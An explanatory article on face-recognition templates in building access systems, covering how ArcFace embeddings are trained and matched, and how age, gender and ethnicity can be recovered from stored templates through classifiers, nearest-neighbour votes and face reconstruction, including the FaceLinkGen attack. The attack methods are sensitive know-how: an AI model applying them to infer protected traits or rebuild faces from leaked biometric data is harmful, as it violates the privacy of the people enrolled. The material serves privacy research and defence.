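# Recovering age and other sensitive traits from stored face-recognition embeddings

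## Face embeddings and the templates that access systems store

Offices, airports and phones use face recognition alongside a badge or password, or instead of one. In current systems, a neural network trained on example images turns each face image into a list of numbers, often 512 of them, called an embedding. The system recognises a person by comparing embeddings. For each person who signs up, it stores a template, which may be the plain embedding or an encrypted or otherwise protected version of it.

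Engineers build embeddings to tell people apart, but researchers have found that embeddings can also be used to predict a person's age, gender and ethnicity. The literature calls such traits, which do not identify anyone by themselves, soft biometrics or attributes. Ross, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Some Research Problems in Biometrics*, warned that extracting traits from biometric data without the person's consent raises the problem of function creep, the use of data for a purpose the person did not agree to.

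### From the camera to the door

To enrol a new employee, the security office takes her picture or scans the one on her badge, and software computes a template from the picture and stores the template under her name. AWS's *Understanding non-storage and storage API operations*, part of the manual for Amazon's cloud face service Rekognition, uses an office like this as an example. The employer uploads badge photos, and the service stores a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each face. When an employee walks in, a camera takes a new picture and the service searches the stored vectors for that face.

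A detector first finds the face in the camera frame and marks some landmarks on it. The software then aligns the image by rotating, scaling and cropping it so that the landmarks fall in standard positions, and the network computes the embedding from the aligned crop. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), the method behind many current systems, used five landmarks, a crop of 112 by 112 pixels and an embedding of 512 numbers. The amount of data shrinks sharply along the way. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026) counts about 2 million pixel values in the camera frame, 12,544 pixels in the aligned crop, 512 numbers in the embedding and a single similarity score at the end. In *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance system that holds all its embeddings in memory, each embedding takes about 2 kilobytes. At that size, the templates of 5,000 employees take up about 10 megabytes.

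The next morning the employee stands in front of the door and the same steps run on a new image. The new embedding never equals the stored one exactly, because the light, the pose and her expression have changed. The system therefore measures how close the two are, usually by cosine similarity:

$$S = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Here *x* is the new embedding, *y* is the template, and the bars denote a vector's length. Dividing by the lengths makes the score depend only on the angle between the two vectors. A score of 1 means they point the same way, and a score of 0 means they are at right angles.

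Suppose that embeddings had three numbers instead of 512. The employee's template is (2, 1, 2) and this morning's embedding is (1, 2, 2). Multiplying the numbers pairwise and adding gives 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Each vector has length 3, so the similarity is 8/(3 × 3), or 0.89, an angle of about 27 degrees. A stranger's embedding is (2, 1, −2), which also has length 3. The sum is 4 + 1 − 4 = 1, so the similarity is 1/9, or 0.11, an angle of about 84 degrees.

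The system accepts a match when the score exceeds a threshold that the operator or vendor has chosen. *City Sentinel* uses 0.35. The access-control system in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) requires both a cosine similarity above 0.4 and a straight-line distance below 1.0. For vectors of length one, the similarity equals 1 − d²/2, where *d* is the distance, so a distance below 1.0 already implies a similarity above 0.5 and the 0.4 condition has no effect.

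Once a match gives the system a name, it looks up which zones that person may enter and decides whether to open the door. It also flags anyone who is in the wrong zone. The system stores these permissions in a separate database record, and the embedding is not used to set them.

### How ArcFace training separates people

The network must place photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people far apart, including people not in its training data. Deng and colleagues trained on labelled collections, the main one containing 5.8 million images of 85,000 people. During training, the software keeps a "centre" for each person, which is a direction in the 512-dimensional space. It scales the embeddings and centres to length one, so that only angles matter, and scores each image against every centre.

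An ordinary classifier only rewards the network for scoring the right centre above the wrong ones. That leaves many images just barely on the correct side. ArcFace makes the task harder by adding a fixed angle, the margin, to the angle between an image and its own person's centre before computing the score. For one image the quantity that training reduces, the loss, is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)} + \sum_{j\neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

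where θ_y is the angle to the right centre, the θ_j are the angles to all the others, *m* is the margin and *s* is a scaling factor. Deng and colleagues set *m* to 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, and *s* to 64.

Suppose a training photograph's embedding lies 40 degrees from its own person's centre and 70 degrees from the only other centre nearby. Without the margin, the two scores are 64 × cos 40° = 49.0 and 64 × cos 70° = 21.9. The loss is practically zero, so training barely moves the embedding any further. With the margin, the 40 degrees count as 68.6, and the score for the right person drops to 23.3, only slightly above the other person's 21.9. The loss is now about 0.22, so training keeps pulling the embedding towards its own centre and away from the other.

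The effect also holds for people the network was not trained on. In a test set of such people, images lay on average 28 degrees from their own person's average embedding, while the nearest other person's average was about 67 degrees away. After training, engineers discard the centres and keep only the network that computes embeddings, so a company can enrol a new employee from a single photograph without retraining it.

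This procedure trains the network on identity labels, without labels for age or gender. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that ArcFace embeddings nevertheless encode gender, age and ethnicity.

### Verification, identification and the place of the template

An access system can use embeddings in two ways. In verification, or one-to-one comparison, the employee claims an identity, for example by presenting a badge, and the system compares her face with the template stored for that identity. In identification, or one-to-many comparison, she doesn't claim an identity. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) defines identification as comparing the new embedding with all the embeddings in a database, called the gallery, and retrieving the most similar ones.

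Identification is more convenient but creates more chances for error. Suppose that one comparison in 10,000 between different people produces a false match. A stranger with a stolen badge is compared with only one employee, but identification compares the stranger with everyone enrolled. With 5,000 employees and independent comparisons, the probability of at least one false match is about 39%. Keeping that probability below 1% requires a threshold at which no more than about two such comparisons in a million produce a false match. The US standards institute NIST therefore treats identification error rates as functions of the number of people enrolled, as in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), which examined one-to-many recognition of travellers in airports.

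The choice between verification and identification also constrains where the template can be stored. Verification works with a template that only the employee carries, on a chip card or a phone. Some cards do the comparison on their own chip, so the template need not leave the card. In a phone version from Suprema, a maker of door readers, the reader sends the template to the user's mobile access card at enrolment and deletes it from its own memory after each match. Identification needs a gallery, which someone other than the employee has to hold. With IDEMIA's VisionPass terminals, a server on the company's premises stores the templates and distributes them to the terminals. With Rekognition, the gallery is in the vendor's cloud.

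Mixed arrangements also exist. The EDPB (2024), the joint board of the EU's data protection regulators, assessed four of them for airports, which Balajawahar (2024) compares. The passenger may hold the template, the airport may hold it in encrypted form while the passenger keeps the key, the airport may hold both the template and the key, or the airline may store the templates in its cloud. In the US, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) recommend local comparison on the user's own device, because an attack on a central system can reach more people at once. The risk of trait inference, the prediction of a trait from a template, depends on who can access the vector in readable form. In a gallery, that is whoever runs the server and anyone who breaks into it.

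### Measures of error

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that a system wrongly accepts. If a tester runs 20,000 such comparisons and the system accepts 2, the rate is 1 in 10,000, the highest that the 2025 NIST guidelines allow. The true match rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that the system correctly accepts. If it accepts 976 out of 1,000, the rate is 97.6%. The remaining 2.4% is the false non-match rate, the share of comparisons in which the system wrongly rejects an employee, who then has to look into the camera again.

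A stricter threshold lowers both the true match rate and the false match rate, so a true match rate means little without the false match rate at which it was measured. Öztürk and colleagues measured a true match rate of 97.6% for an ArcFace network at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, and 96.3% at 1 in 10,000. Their test images came from IJB-C, a collection of photographs and video frames taken under uncontrolled conditions, so the true match rate should be higher for an employee who stands still in front of a door camera. Security staff tend to prefer a strict threshold because, according to NIST, a person whom the system wrongly rejects can try again or use another method.

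Predicting a trait calls for other measures. Plain accuracy misleads when one group is much larger than another. In a warehouse with 90 men and 10 women, a program that outputs "man" for everybody is right 90% of the time without using the templates at all. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy within each group, here 100% for the men and 0% for the women, which gives 50%. That is the chance level for two groups, and for four groups of any size it is 25%. A balanced accuracy of 60% is therefore weak evidence that templates reveal a trait when there are two groups, but strong evidence when there are four.

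Age is a number, so researchers usually report the mean absolute error, the average difference in years between predicted and true age. If three employees are 25, 40 and 60 and the predictions are 30, 38 and 53, the errors are 5, 2 and 7 years and the mean is 4.7. Age prediction also has a chance level, although papers mention it less often. Guessing 40 for all three employees gives errors of 15, 0 and 20 years, a mean of 11.7. In a start-up where everyone is between 25 and 35, guessing 30 every time would never be more than 5 years off, so a mean error of 4 years would be little evidence that the embeddings reveal age.

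Studies of trait inference measure leakage by how well the strongest attacker they test predicts a trait from the templates of people it was not trained on. The result depends on which attackers the researchers try, so a low figure may mean that nobody has tried the right one.

### Traits from the photograph and traits from the vector

Estimating age and gender from a photograph is a separate task from recovering them from a stored embedding. In the access-control system with the double threshold, the bundled face software returns age and gender estimates with each embedding, but a separate component produces them from the image. Rekognition also has a function that returns attributes such as gender for a face in a picture, and it stores nothing from that call. The industry treats this kind of analysis as a different activity from recognition. Biometric Update's *NIST splits FRVT into face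 biometrics and facial analysis evaluations* reported that NIST has accordingly split its testing programme into one evaluation for face recognition and another for face analysis.

The split makes sense for photographs, because an operator has to switch the analysis on before the image is deleted. Access systems often do delete the image. According to AWS's reference page for its enrolment call, *index-faces*, the service does not save the faces it detects, only a feature vector for each. IDEMIA also discards the images and keeps the template, and assures customers that no one can reconstruct the original image from it. That assurance does not address whether age or other traits can be recovered from the template.

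Deleting an employee's photograph may not remove all information about her appearance, because the access system still holds the template computed from it. Engineers designed the template to determine whether two images show the same person, and on da Hora's account of the pipeline, each stage keeps what serves comparison and destroys the rest. Apparent age or gender may be among the things that serve comparison, in which case they would survive in the template's 512 numbers. Anyone who holds the templates could then predict these traits years after enrolment, for the whole workforce at once, without taking new pictures.

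## Why a vector trained to tell people apart also carries their traits

ArcFace training uses no gender labels, but we can still expect a template to carry gender, because identifying a person also determines their gender. Suppose that a template shows exactly which employee it belongs to. The staff records list one gender for each employee, so anyone who can match the template to a name can also look up the gender.

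Öztürk and colleagues state this argument with entropies. The entropy of a trait, H(C), measures how uncertain someone is about the trait before seeing a template. In an office with equal numbers of men and women, the entropy of gender is 1 bit. In the warehouse with 90 men and 10 women it is only 0.47 bits, because "man" is already a good guess. H(C | R) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the template R. If the template determines the identity Y through some function *f*, and the identity determines the trait C through some function *g*, then

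$$C = g(Y) = g(f(R)) \quad\Rightarrow\quad H(C \mid R) = 0$$

A template that revealed nothing about the trait would leave the uncertainty about it unchanged, so H(C | R) would equal H(C). This contradicts the other condition, H(C | R) = 0, because H(C) is above zero for any trait in which people differ. Öztürk and colleagues conclude that removing a trait from a template reduces matching accuracy.

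The argument holds only if each person has one fixed value of the trait and the template determines the person's identity. Research collections usually meet the first condition because their makers attach the gender label to the person, not to each photograph. Real templates meet the second only approximately.

### What imperfect matching allows

If a program names the right employee for 97% of new embeddings, looking up the gender of the person it names gives the right answer at least 97% of the time. Gender accuracy is usually higher than that, because a wrongly named person is often of the right gender.

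A low false match rate is a weaker requirement than identifying each person uniquely. In an office of 2,500 women and 2,500 men, an engineer could pair each woman with a man and give both the same template. Nobody could infer gender from such a template, yet the system would confuse each employee with only one of 4,999 colleagues, a false match rate of about 2 in 10,000. In an office ten times as large, the rate would be about 2 in 100,000, well within the 1 in 10,000 that NIST allows. The dependence argument therefore shows that removing a trait completely reduces accuracy, but in principle the loss could be tiny.

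No engineer could build a network that hides gender by giving each woman the same template as a man. The network has to compute templates from photographs of people who were not in its training data, and nothing in a woman's photograph determines which man should share her template. In practice, hiding gender considerably reduces recognition accuracy. When Öztürk and colleagues brought gender prediction close to chance, the true match rate fell from 97.6% to 82.4% at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

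### Why a classifier can read the traits of strangers

A randomly assigned staff number also identifies an employee perfectly. It determines her gender too, but only for someone with the staff list, which already contains her gender. A classifier trained on staff numbers and genders from another company would do no better than chance on her number. If an attacker can predict the gender of people outside the training data, the templates of women must share something that the templates of men lack. The dependence argument gives no reason to expect such a pattern.

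The training loss doesn't require embeddings to carry traits such as age. Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, note that any random arrangement of people in the embedding space would satisfy such a loss, as long as they are far enough apart. Some identity networks do seem to arrange people in ways largely unrelated to their traits. *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval* (2026) describes a network that recognises patients from retinal photographs, and its embeddings had limited power to predict demographic variables.

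Leroy and colleagues examined five face-recognition networks, including two versions of ArcFace, on photographs of 1,965 celebrities with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "male" and "smiling". For each attribute, they kept at most one photograph per person in each group, so that multiple pictures of one celebrity could not skew the result. They then compared the distances between people who share the attribute with the distances between people who do not. If the networks arranged people at random, the two sets of distances would have the same distribution. The distributions differed for a large majority of the attributes, at a significance level of 0.001.

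Leroy and colleagues attribute the presence of these traits to the interaction of architecture, data and training procedure, without separating their contributions. A likely mechanism is that the network has to distinguish new people by features that differ between faces but stay the same on one face. Leroy and colleagues cite earlier work that found recognition networks rely more on the jawline and facial proportions than on expression and head pose. Jaws differ on average between men and women, so a network that uses the jaw to tell people apart also picks up information about gender.

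In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018) found this pattern in an older network, trained on photographs of 58,020 people. They rendered laser scans of 70 men and 70 women from five angles under two kinds of light, then ran the 1,400 images through the network. The embeddings split roughly into a male and a female region, each containing clusters for individual people. Within each person's cluster, the images were grouped by lighting and then ordered by viewing angle. A linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of an embedding's 512 numbers, identified gender correctly for 98.2% of the images. It also predicted the viewing angle with an average error of 6.3 degrees.

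Hill and colleagues then morphed each face towards the average face, making it less distinctive. The least distinctive faces merged into clusters of different people with the same gender, lighting and viewing angle. So the embeddings were still grouped by gender and photo conditions when little identity information remained.

Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, used 22,357 images of 3,531 people to find where the vector holds gender information. A linear classifier got the gender right 91.1% of the time, though no single number in the vector contained much of that information. About 72% of the 512 numbers differed between men and women, but gender explained on average only 0.45% of the variation in a number, while identity explained 69%. Gender corresponds to a direction that runs across many numbers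 at once, so blanking out one entry does not remove it.

Because gender accounts for so little of the variation, a match need not depend on it much. Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020), in *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, tested six commercial systems on pairs of photographs, one of which had been altered to change the person's apparent sex or race. The systems declared matches that people would not, and the most accurate systems declared the most such matches. A product's match decisions are therefore a poor guide to what someone can extract from its templates.

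Later work has confirmed that gender is present in newer networks, though a simple classifier may miss it. In the ArcFace network of Öztürk and colleagues, a linear classifier reached only 65.1% balanced accuracy on gender, but one with four hidden layers reached 95.8%. They trained the classifiers on one photo collection and tested them on another, which may explain part of the linear classifier's weakness. They also prove that a trait must be in the template if any attacker can predict it above chance. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) found that a person's nearest neighbours among 128-number embeddings gave the right sex and ethnicity label for the large majority of clear images. This test was meant to check the labels, so it is weaker evidence about embeddings than a test with independently verified labels.

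### Traits of a person and traits of a photograph

Hill and colleagues separate properties of the person, such as gender, from properties of the image, such as viewing angle. Leroy and colleagues call a trait person-level if it has the same value in every photograph of someone, and image-level if it can change between photographs, as brightness, a smile or a pair of glasses can. The dependence argument covers only person-level traits, because a network could give a smiling and a serious photograph of the same employee the same embedding without losing any matching accuracy.

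Age at capture, a person's age when the photograph was taken, is an image-level trait. A woman who enrols at 30 and again at 45 is the same person at two ages, so her identity does not determine her age, and the argument does not show that the template must encode it. The argument does apply to her year of birth, which never changes.

Anyone who knows a person's year of birth and date of enrolment can work out their age at enrolment to within a year. If a company enrols its whole workforce in one month, age at enrolment and year of birth are practically the same information.

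Even so, the dependence argument guarantees only that someone who can identify the person and look up her year of birth can find her age, as with the staff number. A classifier trained on other people has to rely on how old the face looked in the photograph. It can estimate age from a template only if the network kept information about apparent age, which it could have discarded.

### Why training discards pose and keeps age

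Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, measured how much information the internal numbers of two face-recognition networks contain about identity, age, sex and yaw (the left-right rotation of the head). Their measure, expressivity, estimates how much seeing these numbers (R) reduces uncertainty about a trait (C), written H(C) − H(C | R). To compute it, they train a small network to distinguish real pairs of a face's numbers and its trait value from shuffled pairs. The better the network distinguishes them, the higher the estimate.

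Dhar and colleagues found that in the early layers of both networks, the estimates for age, sex and yaw were high and the estimate for identity was the lowest. In the final layer, which produces the embedding, sex and yaw had dropped to their lowest values, while identity and age were both high. In *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, Diniz and Schwartz (2021) also found attribute information in the hidden layers of identity networks, which predicted face attributes less than 3 percentage points worse than networks trained for those attributes.

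Dhar and colleagues also followed the final layer during training. In one network, the estimate for yaw fell from 1.13 after 25,000 training steps to 0.59 after 200,000. The estimate for age hardly changed, from 1.22 after 50,000 steps to 1.19 after 200,000, and the error of a linear age predictor stayed at about 8 years. At the end of training, the estimate in both networks was highest for age, followed by sex and then yaw. They infer that age matters most of the three for recognising people.

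The ranking of age above sex is shaky, for reasons that Dhar and colleagues give themselves:

- Most people in the test collection had their pictures taken within a short period, so age was nearly fixed for each person and partly stood in for identity.
- The ages came from another network that estimated them from the face, so the study measured agreement with apparent age and not with true age.
- Age has many possible values, so there is more uncertainty to remove than with sex, and this can raise the estimate.

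The difference between age and yaw during training is less affected by these problems because it compares each measure with its own earlier value on the same images.

The training loss suggests why embeddings carry traits such as age. Training pulls together the photographs of one person, which removes whatever varies among them. A celebrity's photographs show many angles, but if they were taken within two or three years, they show almost no change in age. The network can't distinguish a trait that stays the same across a person's training images from part of that person's identity. Age also helps separate people, since a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old photographed in the same year can't be the same person.

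Leroy and colleagues tested the general mechanism by continuing to train several networks on synthetic faces in which one attribute varied while the person stayed the same. The networks became less sensitive to that attribute. If the explanation holds for age, the amount of age information left in an embedding should depend on how many years each person's training photographs span. That would fit the finding in *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks* (2025) that resistance to age variation depends strongly on the model.

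An embedding can lose pose and lighting and still carry age. Križaj, Plesh and colleagues, in *Deep Face Decoder* (2024), reconstructed face images from embeddings and found that a newer network design discarded pose, scale and position better than an older one. When they averaged the embeddings of several photographs into one template, the reconstructed face was frontal, neutral and well lit. A workplace access system that averages several enrolment pictures would lose much of the pose and lighting in the same way, but the template would still carry the employee's age, because she is the same age in all pictures from one session.

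### Moving a stored embedding to another age

Researchers have long tried to remove age from embeddings so that people can be recognised after many years. In *Finding Missing Children*, Deb, Aggarwal and Jain (2019) write that this field, age-invariant face recognition, assumes that age and identity can be separated in the embedding and that the identity part alone is enough for good matching. They doubt both assumptions, citing studies in which age contributed to recognition accuracy, and they changed the age information in the embedding instead of removing it.

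Their starting point was simple arithmetic. They computed the average FaceNet embedding for people of each age and took the difference between two ages. They then added that difference to one child's embedding:

$$\hat{\phi}^{\,t_2} = \phi^{\,t_1} + \left(\bar{\phi}^{\,t_2} - \bar{\phi}^{\,t_1}\right)$$

Here φ is the child's embedding at age *t*₁, the bars mark averages over many people, and the hat marks the predicted embedding at age *t*₂. For example, suppose an embedding had only three numbers, and the average was (2, 1, 2) at age 5 and (2, 2, 1) at age 30. The difference is (0, 1, −1), so a five-year-old's embedding of (1, 2, 2) becomes (1, 3, 1). When Deb and colleagues turned the shifted embeddings back into images, the faces looked older.

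This alone doesn't prove much, because the photo collection had no identity labels and the averages for different ages were not taken from the same people as they grew up. Some of the difference between the averages could come from who was in each age group.

Deb and colleagues then avoided the problem by training a module on pairs of photographs of the same person at different ages. The module takes an embedding, the current age and a target age, and outputs a new embedding. It has only linear layers and is trained to bring its output close to the embedding of the actual later photograph. They tested it on child celebrities with gaps of more than ten years between photographs. The share of searches that ranked the right child first rose from 40% to 49.6% with FaceNet and from 56.9% to 61.3% with CosFace, another recognition network. In *Child Face Age-Progression via Deep Feature Aging*,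 Deb, Aggarwal and Jain (2020) reported gains from different starting points, from 16.5% to 21.4% with FaceNet and from 60.7% to 66.1% with CosFace. Accuracy improved modestly in all four comparisons.

One set of weights improved matching for many children, so aging must change different people's embeddings in partly similar ways. A classifier needs this regularity to estimate the age of someone it has no record of. The experiments do not show how well such a classifier would work, because the module is given the child's current age. The small gains also suggest that these shared patterns explain only part of how a child's embedding changes.

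An embedding could therefore, in principle, match people perfectly without revealing their age at capture, though the same isn't true of gender. Over long gaps between photos, such an embedding might even match better. Over short gaps, though, age helps to tell people apart. A door system usually compares a person's face with a template made in the last few years, so its vendor has little reason to prefer a network that discards age.

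## How a trait is read from a stored embedding

To infer a trait such as age or gender from a template, someone has to compare it with the embeddings of other people whose traits they know, because the template's 512 numbers can't be interpreted by eye. This requires templates in readable form, a way to compute embeddings in the same space, and photographs of other people labelled with the trait.

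Two embeddings are in the same space if the same network, or compatible networks, computed them. Two unrelated networks can both recognise faces well and still turn the same photograph into different vectors. A classifier trained on one network's embeddings therefore gives meaningless answers on the other's.

### Who could do it

Labelled photographs are easy to get, because researchers have published large collections of them. Access to the templates and the network varies more:

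| Who | Stored templates | Embeddings in the same space |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of the access system | Yes, if its own server holds the gallery | Only if the software lets it export vectors |
| Vendor | Yes, if it hosts the gallery or can log in remotely | Yes, it has the network |
| Insider at either company | Whatever their login opens | Often, through the enrolment software |
| Buyer of the data | Yes | Only if the sale includes the network |
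| Thief | Yes, after a breach | Only if the network is public or the thief gets a copy |

An employer can already look up its employees' dates of birth. It would learn something new from trait inference only about traits missing from its records, such as ethnicity, or about people not on its payroll, such as contractors and visitors.

The vendor is often better placed than the employer to read traits from stored embeddings. Kaushik, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* that a cloud service that receives a face or an embedding for recognition can learn several other details about the user. According to the *AF64 Privacy Overview* for Verkada's face-recognition door reader, the company stores face vectors on the reader and in its cloud, and the customer's administrators do not see them.

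Customers may not know what data their vendor can take. Kimery (2026), in *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID*, reported that auditors of US airport checkpoints found a vendor could extract images of travellers' passports and driving licences without the TSA knowing. The audit concerned images, but a vendor with that kind of access could also take templates without the customer knowing.

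Thieves can also get templates. *LBFTI* (2026), which proposes a way to rebuild faces, lists database leaks, internal breaches and interception in transit as possible sources. *Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks* (Wenger, Falzon and colleagues, 2022) cites reports of leaked face-recognition databases, including a breach of the Biostar security platform that affected millions of users.

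### Training a classifier on other people's faces

The most direct method is to compute embeddings from labelled photographs of strangers, train a classifier to predict the label from the embedding, and apply it to the stored embeddings. The training photographs do not need to include the enrolled employees.

A linear classifier for gender multiplies each number in the embedding *x* by a weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability *p* that the person is a woman:

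$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

The loss for one photograph is −log *p* if the label is "woman" and −log(1 − *p*) if it is "man". For the three-number template (2, 1, 2) from the first section, with weights of (0.5, −1, 0.5) and a *b* of zero, the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so *p* is 0.73. The loss is then 0.31 if the label is "woman" and 1.31 if it is "man". Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average loss over all labelled photographs.

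For age, the program outputs a number of years and is called a regressor. It can use the mean absolute error on the *N* training photographs as its loss, where *a* is a person's true age:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|a_i-(w\cdot x_i+b)\right|$$

A small neural network can find patterns that a weighted sum misses, as in the gender test by Öztürk and colleagues. In *Beyond Identity*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) trained networks of this kind on 113 attributes, using embeddings from ArcFace and from FaceNet, an older recognition network. The embedding passes through a shared layer of 512 units and then through a separate branch for each attribute, which outputs a probability for every possible value. Each branch's loss is the categorical cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right value. The total loss is the sum of the branch losses,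 weighted equally.

Terhörst and colleagues also varied the number and size of the layers. In most cases this changed the accuracy for an attribute by only 1 to 2%, so an attacker doesn't need a clever design.

They trained on 70% of the data and tested on the rest, with no person in both parts. Otherwise, a network could recognise someone from the training photographs and repeat the label, and the test would be a poor measure of how well it works on strangers.

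To see how reliable a prediction was, they repeated it 100 times with random units of the network switched off. They rated a prediction reliable if the probabilities were high and the 100 answers agreed. Someone with a stolen gallery could do the same and keep only the reliable predictions.

Terhörst and colleagues note that a classifier can also fail because the pattern is too complex for it or because there is too little training data.

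### A vote among the nearest faces

An attacker can also skip the training, find the labelled embeddings most similar to the stored template, and let those neighbours vote. Here are the five nearest neighbours of an invented employee:

| Neighbour | Cosine similarity | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | Woman | 31 |
| 2 | 0.31 | Woman | 36 |
| 3 | 0.28 | Man | 52 |
| 4 | 0.26 | Woman | 34 |
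| 5 | 0.21 | Woman | 47 |

Four of the five neighbours are women, so the predicted gender is "woman". Their average age is 200/5 = 40. To give closer neighbours more weight, the attacker can multiply each age by its similarity and divide the total by the sum of the similarities. This gives 54.97/1.40 = 39.3. If the employee is 37, the simple average is off by 3 years and the weighted average by 2.3 years.

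None of the neighbours is the employee. All five similarities are below 0.35, the threshold in *City Sentinel*, so that system would not match any of them to the employee. The vote works only if people with somewhat similar embeddings also tend to share traits.

The result also depends on who is in the labelled collection. If 80% of its people were women, five people picked at random would include four women on average, so the attacker could learn nothing about the employee from the vote in the table. The attacker has to use a balanced collection or compare the vote with the collection's proportions.

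Commercial face-recognition products tend to rate people who share traits as more similar. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2020) compared photographs of 333 volunteers using five commercial algorithms. All five gave higher scores to two different people of the same gender and race than to two people who differed in both. A commercial iris-recognition algorithm showed no such effect. Grouping by gender and race accounted for about 10% of the variation in the face scores, ranging from 6% to 14% across the products. Most of the variation is therefore unrelated to gender or race, so one neighbour is weak evidence and several are better.

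A neighbour vote needs only similarity scores. If a product reports a score for every comparison, not just for accepted matches, its operator could in principle infer traits without seeing a vector. Researchers also use neighbour votes to test templates altered to hide a trait.

### Rebuilding a face from the template

Template inversion generates a face image from an embedding. An engineer trains a program on pairs of photographs and embeddings until, given only an embedding, it can produce a face whose embedding is close to the one it was given. Anyone can then judge the person's age or gender by eye or run an ordinary estimator on the picture. Shahreza, Hahn and Marcel (2024) warn that such pictures may reveal race, gender and age, and *CLIP-FTI* (2025) also lists the exposure of traits as a harm of inversion.

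The attacker in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) can train on unlabeled public photographs or even synthetic faces.

A face rebuilt from a template contains no more information about the employee than the template did. The generator fills gaps with details typical of its training faces, so the picture may clearly show a 50-year-old even if the template held little evidence of age. A good enough classifier working directly on the template should do at least as well as an estimator working on the rebuilt face. Inversion is still useful to an attacker because it requires no labelled faces and produces a picture that people can recognise.

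Inversion works well on unprotected embeddings from open networks. In *Reversing Deep Face Embeddings with Probable Privacy Protection*, Osorio-Roig, Gerlitz and colleagues (2023) used an inversion program trained on one photo collection to rebuild faces from another. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the recognition system matched all the faces rebuilt from ArcFace embeddings to the person in the original photograph, and 99.6% of those rebuilt from embeddings made by ElasticFace, another open network.

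### FaceLinkGen

In *FaceLinkGen*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) attacked three schemes meant to hide a customer's face from services such as online banks, which need to confirm her identity without seeing what she looks like. Her phone converts the photograph into a protected template and sends only that. MinusFace and PartialFace remove the coarse shapes that people see and shuffle the fine detail that recognition networks use. DecoyFace removes the information that would help someone rebuild the face and substitutes information from another person's face.

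The attacker in this study is the service provider. Guo and colleagues call it honest-but-curious, meaning that it runs the service correctly and doesn't break into any systems, but tries to recover customers' faces from the templates it receives. It can run its own photographs through the protection step and see the results, but not how the step works. An employee with access to the data and the protection software would be in the same position.

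Guo and colleagues trained a copy of an ArcFace network to take a protected template and output the embedding that the original network computes from the unprotected face. They then fed the recovered embedding to Arc2Face, an existing program that generates a face from an ArcFace embedding. They trained on photographs of 30,000 people and tested on 2,000 others.

The face-verification services of Face++ and Amazon, at strict settings, checked whether the generated faces showed the right person. These services stood in for human viewers and were not under attack. The table gives the share of generated faces that each service accepted. The first two columns of figures compare the generated face with the photograph the template was made from, and the last column with another photograph of the same person.

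| Source of the generated face | Face++, same photograph | Amazon, same photograph | Amazon, other photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinusFace | 98.0% | 99.4% | 78.4% |
| PartialFace | 99.4% | 99.6% | 89.0% |
| DecoyFace | 81.0% | 74.9% | 41.9% |
| Unprotected ArcFace embedding | – | – | 92.6% |

When the faces were compared with the same photograph, Face++ accepted 81.0 to 99.4% of them across the three schemes, and Amazon accepted 74.9 to 99.6%. Comparing them with another photograph is the fairer test, because embeddings also keep some information about the particular picture. DecoyFace does considerably better on that test, though Amazon still accepted two in five of the faces. DecoyFace's code was not public, so Guo and colleagues rebuilt the scheme from its description.

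Guo and colleagues found that earlier studies concluding that MinusFace and PartialFace resist inversion had trained their attacking network badly. With better training, the same kind of network rebuilt faces that Face++ and Amazon each accepted at least 99.8% of the time. The improved network almost always failed against DecoyFace, with acceptance rates of 1.4% at Face++ and zero at Amazon, so a tester who tried only that network would have declared DecoyFace safe.

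Against MinusFace, the attack came close to its maximum success rate when trained on photographs of only about 2,000 people, so limiting how often someone can use the protection software may not help much. Guo and colleagues also predicted age, gender and race from the protected templates without generating a face.

### "We store no photos"

Like IDEMIA, other vendors of door systems assure customers that nobody can turn a template back into a photograph. Verkada writes that its face credential "cannot be used to reverse-engineer the original image". SAFR's *Privacy-First Facial Authentication* describes the conversion to a template as "one-way and irreversible". Alcatraz says that it deletes the photo and keeps only a one-way encrypted "Facial Signature".

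These statements are true in a narrow sense. The network discards most of the photograph, including the background and the exact pixels, and no one can recover them from 512 numbers. Guo and colleagues produced a new picture of the same person. But this distinction does little to reassure an employee who worries that strangers could see her face if they can generate one that Amazon's service matches to hers. With plain ArcFace embeddings, the service matched the generated face to the right person 92.6% of the time, even when the comparison was with another photograph.

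Even if inversion were impossible, a classifier or a neighbour vote could still predict traits from the template directly.

Guo and colleagues did not test these vendors' products, which may use other networks. Verkada and SAFR also encrypt stored templates, which protects them from a thief who doesn't have the key but not from someone who does.

### Matching the template to a named person

An attacker who knows whose template it is can look up the person's age. This is usually easy in an access system, which stores the template under the employee's name. A thief who has only the vectors could compute embeddings from named photographs, such as those on a company's staff page, and search for a match. Trait removal can't prevent this kind of identification as long as the template still works for recognition.

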